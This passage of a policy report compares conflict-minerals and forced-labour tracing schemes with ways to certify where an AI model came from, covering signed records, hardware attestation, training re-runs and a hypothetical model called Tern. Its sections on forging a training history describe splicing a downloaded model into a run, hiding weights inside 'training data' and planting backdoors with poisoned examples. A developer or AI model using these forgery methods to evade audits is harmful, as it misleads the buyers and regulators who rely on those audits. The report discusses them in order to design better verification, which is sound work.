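Defenders of the Kimberley Process cite the fall in conflict diamonds. Bin Sulayem, in *Indispensable integrity*, writes that their share of the world market fell from an estimated 4 to 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. He has chaired the Process and runs the Dubai free zone through which a large part of the world's rough diamonds pass, so he has a stake in the scheme's reputation. The fall is real, but the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone had ended before the scheme began. The figure also covers only diamonds that finance rebels,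 not those that finance a government's violence.

Tax revenue is better evidence for the scheme. Governments collected more export duty once every legal parcel had to pass through one office, which helped poor countries recovering from war. A former manager at De Beers, the diamond company, also told Mitchell that some rough stones became cheaper in Antwerp after 2003 because dealers had grown afraid of rebel goods. If so, the scheme cost rebels money even when their stones got through. Mitchell calls this evidence anecdotal.

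### The quarrel over consensus

The critics' strongest argument is that a government certifying its own exports has little reason to look for faults, since admitting one casts doubt on the certificates it has already issued. The scheme doesn't require companies to undergo independent audits or publish the results, so other governments have no outside data to check a certificate against. IPIS adds that reviews have become rarer and shallower, and that a yes-or-no verdict leaves little room for a country to improve gradually.

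Bin Sulayem answers that 86 countries would not have bound themselves without a consensus rule. In his view, Kimberley sets a legal minimum that national courts can enforce, and companies can go further by investigating human rights and labour conditions. He also notes that traders must give each buyer a written warranty, and that diamond exchanges can expel those who break the rules. He is right that a state can punish a false declaration, and that a voluntary corporate pledge carries no equivalent penalty. But requiring consensus has had serious drawbacks, as the long dispute over the meaning of "conflict diamond" shows.

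Since 2003, the term "conflict diamonds" has covered rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance war against legitimate governments. It excludes diamonds from a mine where a state army has seized control and shot the diggers, and those from a Russian mine whose taxes help pay for the invasion of Ukraine. Efforts to widen the definition failed in 2019 and 2022. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* recounts how five days of talks in Dubai collapsed in November 2025. Western countries wanted the definition to include state forces, and many African producers replied that this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty.

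The Kimberley Process's next attempt to agree on a new definition of conflict diamonds failed in New Delhi on 4 December 2026. Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, an industry body, had told the opening session, "We need a decision on two words." According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, he will now ask Ghana, the incoming chair, to restart the talks. Campaigners said members could not even agree to acknowledge concerns about Russia. The G7 and the EU had already restricted Russian diamonds without waiting for the scheme.

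A scheme for AI models could not work with a definition fixed for 23 years. The General Services Administration went through three versions of its AI clause between March and October 2026. Allied governments that certify models together would do better to let a majority amend the technical definitions, even if a few countries stay out as a result.

### How companies trace minerals

For tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, governments chose to put the duty on companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, wrote the guidance that nearly all of these companies follow. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists its five steps:

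1. Establish strong management systems in the company.
2. Identify and assess the risks in the supply chain.
3. Design a strategy to respond to those risks, and carry it out.
4. Have an independent third party audit the due diligence of smelters and refiners.
5. Report on the work every year.

The fourth step concentrates checking at a control point, a stage where most of the goods pass through a few firms. A Congolese official estimated that the country has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for these minerals, many of them remote and some dangerous to visit, but a limited number of smelters process the ore for the whole world. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) give a second reason to check at the smelters in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*. Melting destroys the mineralogical and chemical features that could show where ore came from, so an auditor who checks after that stage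 has only paperwork to examine.

Congress turned the idea into law in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that implements it, a listed company first works out whether its products need any of the four metals. If they do, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending questionnaires to suppliers. If it has reason to believe that the metal may come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and may not be scrap, it must investigate the source and chain of custody and publish a report. Companies may keep buying the metal whatever they find.

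EU Regulation 2017/821, in effect since January 2021, applies the OECD standard further up the supply chain. It binds firms that import more than set volumes of the ores and metals, and leaves out makers of finished goods. An importer of tin ingots is much closer to the smelter than a phone seller is, so it has fewer suppliers to question.

In April 2014 an appeals court held that the American rule violated the constitutional protection of free speech by making companies declare on their websites that products had "not been found to be DRC conflict free". The disclosure plan for Chinese AI would also require a statement on company websites. Requiring companies to name a base model is probably easier to defend than requiring a label that implies blame, but officials should expect a similar lawsuit.

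In 2017 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against companies that left out the description of their due diligence. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) says this relief still applies, although companies must still file. A Tulane University survey, summarised in JD Supra's *Tulane Releases Study*, put the first-year cost of filing at $709.7 million, or about $546,000 per company.

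### How many companies found an answer

After nine years of practice, most companies still could not say where their metal came from. GAO drew a random sample of 100 from the 1,017 filings made in 2023. After the initial inquiry, an estimated 63 per cent of companies gave some preliminary answer about origin. Almost all then went on to full due diligence, and 62 per cent of those could not determine whether their minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours. Another 33 per cent concluded that the minerals may have come from there, and none could rule it out. In GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings, the share that could not determine origin was 53 per cent. Each estimate has a margin of error of up to ten points, so the rate may not have risen.

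Only 15 per cent of the companies that performed due diligence said they could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those companies said the minerals had not. Apple's filing for 2025 uses typical wording. Apple found "no reasonable basis for concluding" that any smelter or refiner in its supply chain had financed or benefited such groups, according to the technology site 9to5Mac. That finding is limited to the evidence Apple had seen, much of which came from outside audit programmes.

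The questionnaires were a large part of the problem. A company may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers. Some never reply, and others list sources for everything they make, including products the company never bought. Smelters also treat their sources as trade secrets, so some audit programmes tell buyers only whether a source is high-risk or low-risk, or publish one pooled list of countries for all the smelters they audit. AI developers are at least as secretive about training data, and an auditor who examined it might have to accept similar limits on what the certificate reveals.

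The rule did change which smelters companies bought from. Baik and colleagues counted the smelters named in filings from 2014 to 2018 and found that the certified share gradually rose. After a smelter was certified, more companies bought from it, directly or through suppliers. Companies also shifted further towards certified smelters when more people downloaded their filings, so publicity seems to have had some of the deterrent effect that American officials hope for with Chinese models.

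### What happened in Congo

Congress passed a law meant to cut off money to armed groups. Many companies responded by giving up Congolese minerals altogether, which was simpler than finding out which mines were clean. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, describe how two coalitions of electronics companies refused to buy from smelters that could not prove their minerals were conflict-free. One Malaysian smelter, which had been buying up to 80 per cent of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying it. Chinese buyers, whom the American law did not reach, kept buying at a steep discount. A control point gives whoever runs it enormous influence, and in this case miners bore most of the burden.

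Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, tried to measure the boycott's effect on infant deaths. They studied villages within 20 kilometres of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine inside the zone that companies were avoiding. They compared these with villages near such mines outside the zone, and with villages inside it but far from a mine. Before the law, infant mortality had followed similar trends in all of them. Afterwards, it rose near the targeted mines from 60 deaths per 1,000 births to an estimated 146. Deaths also rose near mines that no armed group had controlled, and mothers there had fewer goods such as bed nets, which prevent malaria. They found no such effect near gold mines, which the boycott barely affected.

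These numbers cover births up to 2013, so they reflect the boycott, not the reporting system that followed. Congo's president also banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Parker and colleagues count the ban as a probable response to section 1502, but if Congolese politics caused it instead, fewer of the deaths can be attributed to the law.

Studies of violence disagree more. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, were the first to test the policy statistically, with data up to 2012. They found that looting of civilians increased and fighting shifted towards gold areas. Stoop and colleagues repeated the test with 2,282 mining sites instead of 659, and with three more years of data. They compared territories that the policy targeted with the rest of eastern Congo, before and after July 2010. In targeted territories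 with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44 per cent, looting by 51 per cent and violence against civilians by 28 per cent.

GAO extended the period to the end of 2022 and found no sign that the SEC rule had reduced violence. In the average targeted territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month was 43 to 95 per cent higher than before the law. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change the results.

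Baik and colleagues reached a more favourable answer with a different design. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared conflict in mining areas and other areas, in the countries the law covers and elsewhere, before and after the first filings in 2014. Conflicts in the covered mining areas fell by about 35 per cent relative to the others. However, their data start in 2010, so the period before the filings includes the boycott, and some of the fall could be a recovery from the damage the earlier studies found. Their main sample also consists of industrial mines, whereas most Congolese miners work by hand.

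The studies agree more about gold. Baik and colleagues studied small mines in eastern Congo and found less conflict where tin, tantalum and tungsten predominate, and weak evidence of more conflict where gold predominates. Gold is easy to carry, hide and melt, so armed groups that lost income from other metals had good reason to move to it.

Government restrictions on models built on Chinese weights could cause a similar shift, because developers can train on a Chinese model's answers instead, which leaves much less evidence. The boycott also has a likely parallel, since large buyers may drop every open-weight model whose history is incomplete, including harmless ones from small laboratories that never kept records.

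### When the importer has to prove it

Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in response to reports that Chinese authorities were forcing Uyghurs and other minorities to work. Under the Act, in force since June 2022, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) presumes that any good made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list, involved forced labour. The presumption still applies when inputs pass through other countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* warns importers that CBP may detain a product from a second country if its materials trace back to Xinjiang at any level of the supply chain.

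An importer whose goods CBP has stopped can argue that the law doesn't apply, because nothing in the product came from Xinjiang or a listed company. Or the importer can accept the link and show by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to work. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) calls this standard demanding and says few such attempts succeed. The government added 43 companies to the list in August 2026.

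The presumption keeps a lot of goods out. Thompson Hine's *UFLPA Annual Strategy Update* (2025) gives official totals to 1 August 2025 of more than 16,700 shipments detained, worth about $3.7 billion, and over 10,000 denied entry, worth nearly $900 million. The denied shipments made up about 60 per cent of those detained but only about a quarter of their value. Importers of expensive goods may be better able to pay for the tracing, although the totals do not show what happened to the remaining shipments.

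Importers have become much less likely to get detained shipments released. CBP's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Enforcement Statistics* (2023) lists 6,315 shipments, of which officers had released 2,724, or 43 per cent. Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy* puts the average before 2025 at about half. An earlier note by Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that CBP stopped about 7,325 shipments in fiscal year 2025 and released about 6.5 per cent. CBP also shifted to stopping much cheaper goods. JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement* reports that the value of detained shipments fell from $1.58 billion in 2023 to about $183 million in 2025.

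Holland & Knight (2026) counts 17,651 shipments detained and 10,959 denied between the start of fiscal 2025 and April 2026. These figures may not be comparable with the older ones because CBP now counts every import transaction separately. CBP's published data combine both kinds of release, so they do not show how many importers proved that their workers were free and how many proved only that their cotton came from somewhere else. They also do not measure whether forced labour in Xinjiang has declined.

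The presumption gives importers a reason to collect records before shipping, because a company that reports "origin unknown" cannot sell its goods. The presumption works because the goods are sitting in a port. With AI models, a government buyer can apply the same pressure by refusing to sign a contract.

### Looking for a control point in AI

Smelters were a good control point because there were few of them, most metal passed through them, and they were the last place where anyone could examine the ore. Nothing in the production of AI models has all three advantages.

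There are almost few enough base-model developers for this role. Perhaps a few dozen organisations train large models from scratch, and each knows exactly which file it released. Alibaba could publish a signed list of hashes for every version of Qwen at almost no cost, and would have a reason to, since customers want to avoid tampered copies. Its statements would be less reliable on whether it had trained Qwen on an American model's answers, because admitting it could bring sanctions or a lawsuit. A base-model developer also cannot track what others do with its model after release, so it cannot tell a German buyer whether Tern descends from it.

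Cloud providers, which rent out computers in large data centres, see a later stage. Three American companies have well over half of the world market. The operator of a data centre in Norway could confirm from its billing records how many chips the Canadian firm rented and for how long, which would support Tern's entry of 100 units. But providers do not normally inspect what their customers compute, and merging two models or removing safeguards takes so little computing that a developer can avoid the large providers.

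The company that hosts a finished model is better placed to vouch for its origin, because it holds the file and can compute its hash. Hosts sometimes also know which base model it was built from. Fireworks AI, for example, must have known that Composer 2 came from Kimi. A government could require hosts to tell business customers which base model a service runs on, when the host knows. That would have told Fynn what he used a debugging server to find out.

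Download platforms handle the most models. On Hugging Face, the American site that hosts the largest collection of open models, an uploader can name the base model, but the platform does not verify the entry. Hugging Face could compare the hash of each new file with the hashes of files it already stores to catch anyone who renamed a model without changing it, but even light fine-tuning would defeat this check. The platform also never receives models whose makers do not publish the weights, such as Tern and Composer 2.

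The best counterpart to the smelter is therefore the company that does the last substantial training. It holds the parent model's file, the new training text and the logs together, and a buyer of the finished model may receive none of them. There are thousands of such companies, too many to audit the way smelters are audited. Governments can start with those that want to sell to public agencies, hospitals or banks. They also have an advantage over mineral inspectors, because further training usually leaves some measurable traces of the parent model, which an examiner can compare with the company's account.

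### Who should vouch for Tern

Under a Kimberley-style scheme, the Canadian government would issue the certificate. Officials in Ottawa could inspect the firm's offices, but they would have to rely on the firm's account of what happened in Norway and the Chinese developer's account of how it made the base. They would also be judging their own country's export. If the allies copied the ban on trade with non-members, Tern's Chinese base would disqualify it. If they admitted China to avoid this and kept the consensus rule, China could veto any definition it disliked. A government's signature would still be useful in a narrower role, because Canada could make it a crime to give a false statement of ancestry, and foreign buyers could rely on that threat.

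A presumption of Chinese ancestry would make no difference to Tern, whose maker admits that ancestry, but it would affect a competitor that says its model has no Chinese ancestor. To prove this by clear and convincing evidence, the competitor would need training records going back to the model's initial random weights. A small laboratory that had deleted its logs would fail even if it was telling the truth. The American agency should therefore apply a presumption only when there is a specific reason for suspicion, such as a close match between the model and a Chinese one. CBP's presumption likewise requires a link to Xinjiang or to a listed company.

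Due diligence suits Tern best because the Canadian firm has to trace only one base model, one source of training text and one data centre, which is far easier than questioning 1,000 suppliers. Under the OECD's steps, it would make a named manager responsible and keep the hashes and training logs. It would list the risks that come with the base model, such as a hidden backdoor, then test for them or choose another base model. An outside auditor would examine the firm's records, as auditors now examine a smelter's. The firm would report on every version it released, since an annual report would be out of date after the first update.

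The American conflict-minerals rule lets a company answer "unable to determine" and carry on, and the agency should not copy that feature. The contract should state in advance which gaps rule a model out. If Tern's records stopped before the Norwegian training, for example, the agency could reject the model, while a German company with less at stake might accept the gap and pay less.

However carefully the firm worked, it could report only what the Chinese developer had published about how the base model was made. The agency has to decide before it sees any bids whether that is enough, because the same answer will apply to every product built on open weights from a developer that will not open its records.

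## Gathering records of where and how a model was trained

The Canadian firm can document Tern's history in many ways, from a signed letter to a mathematical proof that the training happened as described. The table lists these records roughly from weakest to strongest. The stronger ones cost more, and a firm has to set most of them up before training begins.

| Record | What it can show | Main cost | Whom a buyer must trust | State in 2026 |
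|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's statement | what the developer will put its name to | almost nothing | the developer | in everyday use |
| Model bill of materials | the models, data and tools the developer lists | staff time | the developer | usable, but hard to verify |
| Signed files | who vouched for a file, and that it has not changed since | almost nothing | whoever holds the signing key | mature |
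| Logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | a plausible course of training | storage | the developer, until someone tests the records | routine |
| Hardware attestation (a statement signed by the machine) | which program and data went in, and which weights came out | special equipment and set-up | the chip's designer and manufacturer | early systems, mainly for fine-tuning |
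| Re-running parts of the training | that the sampled parts happened as recorded | a share of the original compute | whoever repeats the training | demonstrated on models of 1 to 2 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof (a mathematical proof that keeps the data secret) | that a stated computation took place | enormous amounts of compute | the mathematics and the proof software | research |

### Statements, lists and signatures

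A developer's statement is useful mainly because a court may be able to punish a false one. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) point out that a developer could present only part of its training data without anyone noticing. They add that even well-meaning developers have reasons to under-report, because training involves many unplanned experiments and late changes.

A model bill of materials breaks the statement into items. Tern's would contain the facts required for its certificate, along with the training program and its settings. If researchers later found a backdoor in the base model, a buyer could search its lists for every affected product. The US Army asked companies for ideas on such a list in November 2023.

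Software companies already publish bills of materials for their programs. An inspector who doubts one can often recompile the source code and compare the result with the finished program. This doesn't work for models, as Aguirre and Millet explain, because the same code and data can produce different weights on a second attempt, and repeating a large training run costs too much. A bill of materials is still a good way to organise claims about a model, but each entry needs evidence from elsewhere.

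Signatures protect the files on the list. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the usual security standard, which is that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot forge a valid signature on a new one. Software publishers have relied on signatures for decades, and signing a file of weights is no harder than signing software.

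A related technique, the cryptographic commitment, fixes a piece of information without revealing it. Before training began, the Canadian firm could combine its training text with a secret random number, hash the result, and give an auditor the hash, which would reveal nothing about the text. If the firm later revealed the text and the number, the auditor could check that they matched the hash, so the firm could not substitute a more respectable dataset afterwards. This takes very little effort, but the firm has to do it in advance.

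### What Upstage showed in Seoul

Logs record a training run's settings and progress, including its loss, which measures the model's prediction errors. Developers also save checkpoints, mainly so that they can resume training after a crash. Both can help show whether a model was built from an existing one, because a model that starts from random weights has a much higher loss at first than a copy of a trained model.

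Upstage, one of the teams in South Korea's national AI programme, relied on such records in January 2026. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs a smaller company called Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu. He had compared the models' LayerNorm weights, a small group of numbers that keep signals inside a model at a steady scale, and found them 96.8 per cent similar.

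Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the next day in front of about 70 people from industry and government. Digital Today reports that about 2,000 more watched the livestream. Kim showed logs and checkpoints from three months of training. The loss started high and gradually fell, while the model's scores on a test of general knowledge rose.

Kim also argued that LayerNorm weights look alike in unrelated models, and that they made up only about 0.0004 per cent of Solar. According to Digital Today, he concluded that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different. That doesn't follow, because the size of the disputed part is not evidence about the rest. But he was right that the similarity meant little. Sionic AI, the accuser's own company, repeated the comparison in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, using a measure that ignores the weights' shared average. The similarity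 between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01, whereas a known descendant of GLM scored about 1.0. It added that LayerNorm weights alone cannot settle whether one model descends from another.

Ko apologised within two days of making the charge. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* dates the apology to 2 January, and Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* dates it to 3 January. Ko had also complained that Upstage used Zhipu's training code without credit, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Kim replied that such code is not public, but acknowledged that Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the model and said it had corrected the licence notice.

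The government accepted Upstage's account. The company passed the first official evaluation on 15 January, although *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that evaluators faulted it for not citing open-source models. It passed the second in August (Asia Business Daily, 2026).

The session and the new comparison of weights ended the dispute, but the session was weaker as proof, because Upstage had produced the records itself and the press accounts do not mention any outsider repeating part of the training. *How Upstage proved the origin of their leading AI model*, in which Weights & Biases advertises the platform that stored the logs, stresses that every run was time-stamped. A time stamp from another company makes it harder to invent a training history afterwards, but such a platform generally stores whatever its customer's software sends.

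Anyone could download and compare the published weights, which made them more independent evidence. Venture Square concluded that the industry lacked an agreed procedure for checking such claims. Yoo (2026) wrote in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the affair opened a wider debate about trust and scrutiny in national projects. A certifier could have asked Upstage for its random starting weights and first few checkpoints, then repeated the training between them.

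### Machines that sign for their own work

Hardware attestation lets a buyer rely more on a machine's signature than on the developer's claims. Aguirre and Millet describe AICert, a 2024 prototype from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and the start-up Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers. When the server starts, the module records hashes of the basic software, so any tampering changes the recorded hashes. AICert then links the hashes of the training program and data to the hash of the finished weights, and the module signs the result.

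AICert was built for fine-tuning, so it would suit the Norwegian part of Tern's history well. But the prototype worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with data that was public on the internet. Nobody outside the project had audited it, and it could not detect poisoned data.

Some newer chips can also run a job in a sealed area that even the computer's operator cannot look into. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such hardware can certify that a particular program produced a particular output from a given input. It can also confirm which website supplied some data, but not whether the data are accurate. For Tern, the hardware could certify that a file of text went into the training, but the firm would need separate evidence that an American model had written the text.

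An attested history can show a model's full ancestry only if it begins with random weights or with a published model whose hash the certifier knows. Suppose a developer lightly retrained a Chinese model on an ordinary computer, called the result its own, and used attested hardware for everything afterwards. Each signature would be genuine, but the history wouldn't show where the starting file came from. A developer could also hide certificates for jobs it didn't want the certifier to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips could count the certificates they issue, so that a missing one would be noticeable.

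Attestation also depends on the people who design and make the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that companies build commercial security features for ordinary threats and often rush their testing. For agreements between rival states, they consider a jointly designed security chip, with inspectors at the factory. They also consider fitting two security processors, one from each bloc, which might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent. Allies could accept weaker safeguards, but Germany would still have to decide how far to trust an American chip company that the US government can put under legal pressure.

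### Repeating a sample of the training

A certifier can avoid relying on the developer's hardware by repeating part of the work. Baker and colleagues describe the basic method, which goes like this:

1. The developer commits to its checkpoints, training data, program and settings, so that it cannot change them later.
2. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. For each pair, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and trains it on the data that the developer says came next.
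4. The verifier compares the resulting weights with the later checkpoint.

The checkpoints must include the running averages that the training program uses to adjust the weights, because without them a rerun would differ from the original training at the next step. If the rerun matches the recorded results, the verifier has good evidence that this segment of the training happened as recorded.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the segments are false. A single random check misses the fraud with probability 0.98, so 50 checks all miss it with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore:

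1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

With 150 checks, the chance rises to 95 per cent. But if only one segment in 1,000 is false, the verifier needs about 950 different checks to have the same chance of finding it, which means repeating nearly the whole run.

This matters because a developer may need to falsify only one segment to cheat. For example, a competitor of Tern's that claims its model has no ancestor could train a model from random weights for a while, then insert a downloaded Chinese model as the next checkpoint and continue training. All the training before and after the swap would be genuine. If the run has 1,000 segments, 50 random checks have a 5 per cent chance of including the false one.

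Baker and colleagues recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment. A splice like this would probably cause a sudden jump in the weights, and the verifier could then repeat the suspicious segment. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies a similar idea to outsourced fine-tuning. It examines how ranking segments by loss and by the size of their weight changes affects how much training an auditor has to repeat.

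Random re-running is much better at exposing a largely invented training history than at ruling out a small, deliberate change. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, note that a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Those examples may all fit in one segment and need not cause any obvious jump.

For Tern, the extra computation would be manageable. If the firm divided its 100 units of training into 1,000 equal segments, repeating 150 of them would take 15 units. Storage could be a bigger problem. If Tern were the size of Kimi K2.5, each checkpoint would need about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 would need about 2 petabytes, even without the running averages. Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce storage, but each check would take more computation.

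### Why honest results differ

A verifier who repeats a segment correctly may still get slightly different weights. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the answer. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

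Training involves vast numbers of additions, and different chips group them differently, so their results can differ slightly. Donaghy and colleagues list other causes, including chips that treat extremely small numbers as zero and random-number generators that give different sequences from the same starting value. Each difference may be tiny, but later steps build on it. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that a verifier therefore cannot reject a computation just because repeating it gives a result that differs in a few digits.

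One solution is to allow a small error. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments, hardware noise was small compared with the signs of cheating. But a forger could exploit any allowance, and nobody knows how small it can safely be for every kind of model.

The other solution is to make every chip calculate in exactly the same way. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn did this for OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights. Their software fixes the order of every sum and of the training data, whatever the number of chips. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer and expect a result identical to the last bit. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so the plan is for many people to check different steps.

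OPEN-1B shows that exact re-running works on a real language model, but Kimi K2.5 is about 650 times as large. Fixing the order of the calculations also slows them somewhat. Gensyn published everything, including its training data, whereas a commercial developer would probably insist that an auditor examine its data in private.

### How to forge a training history

Re-running a recorded calculation can confirm that it gives the recorded result, but this doesn't by itself show that the developer obtained the model that way. A thief with a finished model could work backwards, inventing earlier checkpoints and altering the training data until a short stretch of training from each checkpoint produces the next.

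In 2021 researchers proposed proof-of-learning, a scheme in which a developer saves checkpoints during training to prove that it trained the model. They argued that forging this record would take as much computation as training the model honestly. Others soon found ways to forge it with less computation, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recounts. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) concluded that nobody could make the scheme provably secure without a better theory of how training works.

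Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a stronger version called proof-of-training-data. The developer commits in advance to a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, so a forger can't choose a convenient starting point or arrange the data to steer the model. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the text it has supposedly just seen, because models briefly memorise recent material. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof-of-learning.

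A model can memorise all the declared data and still have been trained on other data. Liu and Sharma (2026) say in *Training Witnesses* that the memorisation test therefore rarely detects added data. Baker and colleagues point out that the training program could also be fraudulent. It might read ready-made weights hidden in the "training data" and copy them into the model. Re-running such a program would produce the same model without exposing the fraud, so the verifier has to inspect the code as well.

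Reinforcement learning makes checking even harder. A developer can fix the order of a collection of documents in advance, but can't do the same for the attempts that a model such as Composer 2 writes during training, because those depend on its current weights. A verifier could also repeat the generation, which takes more computation and adds more small numerical differences. Alternatively, it could accept the saved attempts as data, but then the developer might slip in answers from an undeclared model. The Canadian firm avoids this problem because Tern's training text existed before training began.

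Liu and Sharma's own system builds the record while training runs. After each update, a program adds a signed summary of the weights and data to a chain, and it repeats some randomly chosen updates. On a model with about 2 billion weights, this slowed training by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent. The developer does not have to reveal its training method to the public. But the fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot extract or forge its secrets. Cryptographers have broken many earlier programs of this kind, so a certifier should have independent experts try to break the system before relying on it.

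### Proving the training without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof would solve the confidentiality problem by letting a developer convince others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Canadian firm could prove that running a committed program on the Chinese base model and a committed dataset produced Tern. A German auditor could verify this without seeing the dataset or trusting the chips in Norway.

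Proofs of training are slow to produce. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second to prove one training update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of Kimi K2.5 could take about 29 hours, and training involves a great many updates. Proof methods for fine-tuning are more promising because some kinds of fine-tuning change only a small set of added weights. *ReplayAudit* names two recent systems, VeriLoRA and VFT, that produce private proofs for one such kind.

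Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody had connected proofs for every stage, from collecting data to answering a user. They also knew of no common standard for exchanging such proofs outside specific systems such as certain blockchains. Allied governments would need such a standard before a German office could routinely check a proof made in Canada. Even a perfect proof would not show, for example, who wrote the training text or whether they had permission to use an American model to write it.

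### Where the chips were

Some origin rules depend on where training took place, and signal delay can provide evidence of that. A server at a known location sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

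If a server in Oslo received a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 600 kilometres. A chip in Beijing, about 7,000 kilometres away, could not reply in less than about 47 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Measurements from several servers further narrow the area where the chip could be.

The method could therefore easily rule out China. Proving that Tern's chips were in Norway would be harder, since Stockholm and Copenhagen are also within 600 kilometres of Oslo. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the secret key as the main weakness. If someone extracted it, a computer in Oslo could answer for a chip anywhere in the world. They say chips will probably need better protection first, whereas inspectors could visit data centres and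 count the chips immediately if the owners let them in.

A chip's location doesn't show which model it trained. A dozen customers might use the same chips in Norway in a month, and a firm could train a model elsewhere, then copy the weights to Norway. To link Tern to the Norwegian chips, a certifier would need hardware attestation from those chips that included the hash of Tern's weights. For a model like Composer 2, whose developers used chips in three regions, a certificate would have to list each location and how much training took place there.

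### What Tern's maker could supply

The Canadian firm can provide a fairly strong record of its own work. It can sign a bill of materials and the finished weights, and give an auditor its training text, program, logs and checkpoints. The Norwegian data centre can confirm the rental and, if its equipment allows, attest to the training. The American company whose model wrote the text may be able to confirm from its own records that the firm was a customer. Without that confirmation, the firm can show which text it used but can't reliably show where it came from.

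Re-running the training would be especially useful for the first segment. The Chinese base model is public, so the auditor can download it, compare its hash with the one in the bill of materials, and train it on the firm's first batch of text. If the result matches the first checkpoint, and the later segments also pass their checks, the auditor has good evidence that Tern descends from that file. The auditor would need a secure place to do this work. Scher and Thiergart call a shared data centre that rival states would trust "a tall order", but Canada, Germany and the United States could more easily agree on an approved laboratory.

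Only the Chinese publisher of Tern's base model is likely to hold the full dataset, random seed, logs and early checkpoints from that model's training. It may also be the only party that knows which other models generated its training text. If the publisher deleted the checkpoints, neither the Canadian firm nor a government can recreate them from the released weights. If it said that its model had no ancestor, a sceptical buyer would have to look for evidence in the released weights.

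## Testing a finished model for its ancestry

Laboratories can sometimes tell where cotton, timber or ore came from without relying on paperwork. A cotton plant takes up local rainwater, and the ratio of heavy to light oxygen atoms in rain varies with climate, altitude and distance from the sea. Wood contains similar ratios, and tree DNA often differs between regions. Tantalum ores differ in age and trace elements between deposits. A technician measures these features in a sample and looks for the closest match in a reference library of samples with recorded origins.

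Gaps in the library limit what the technician can conclude. If nobody has collected cotton from a district, a sample from there will match nothing, or will match another district with similar rain. Yarn spun from several countries' cotton gives an average reading, which may resemble the reading for a place none of the cotton came from.

A tester with no training records can examine an AI model in much the same way, using published base models as the library. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool from 2026, has a library of measurements from about 150 base models by more than 20 publishers. The tester can measure the original models exactly, which isn't possible with cotton, but the library can't include a model that its developer never released.

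### What stays in the weights

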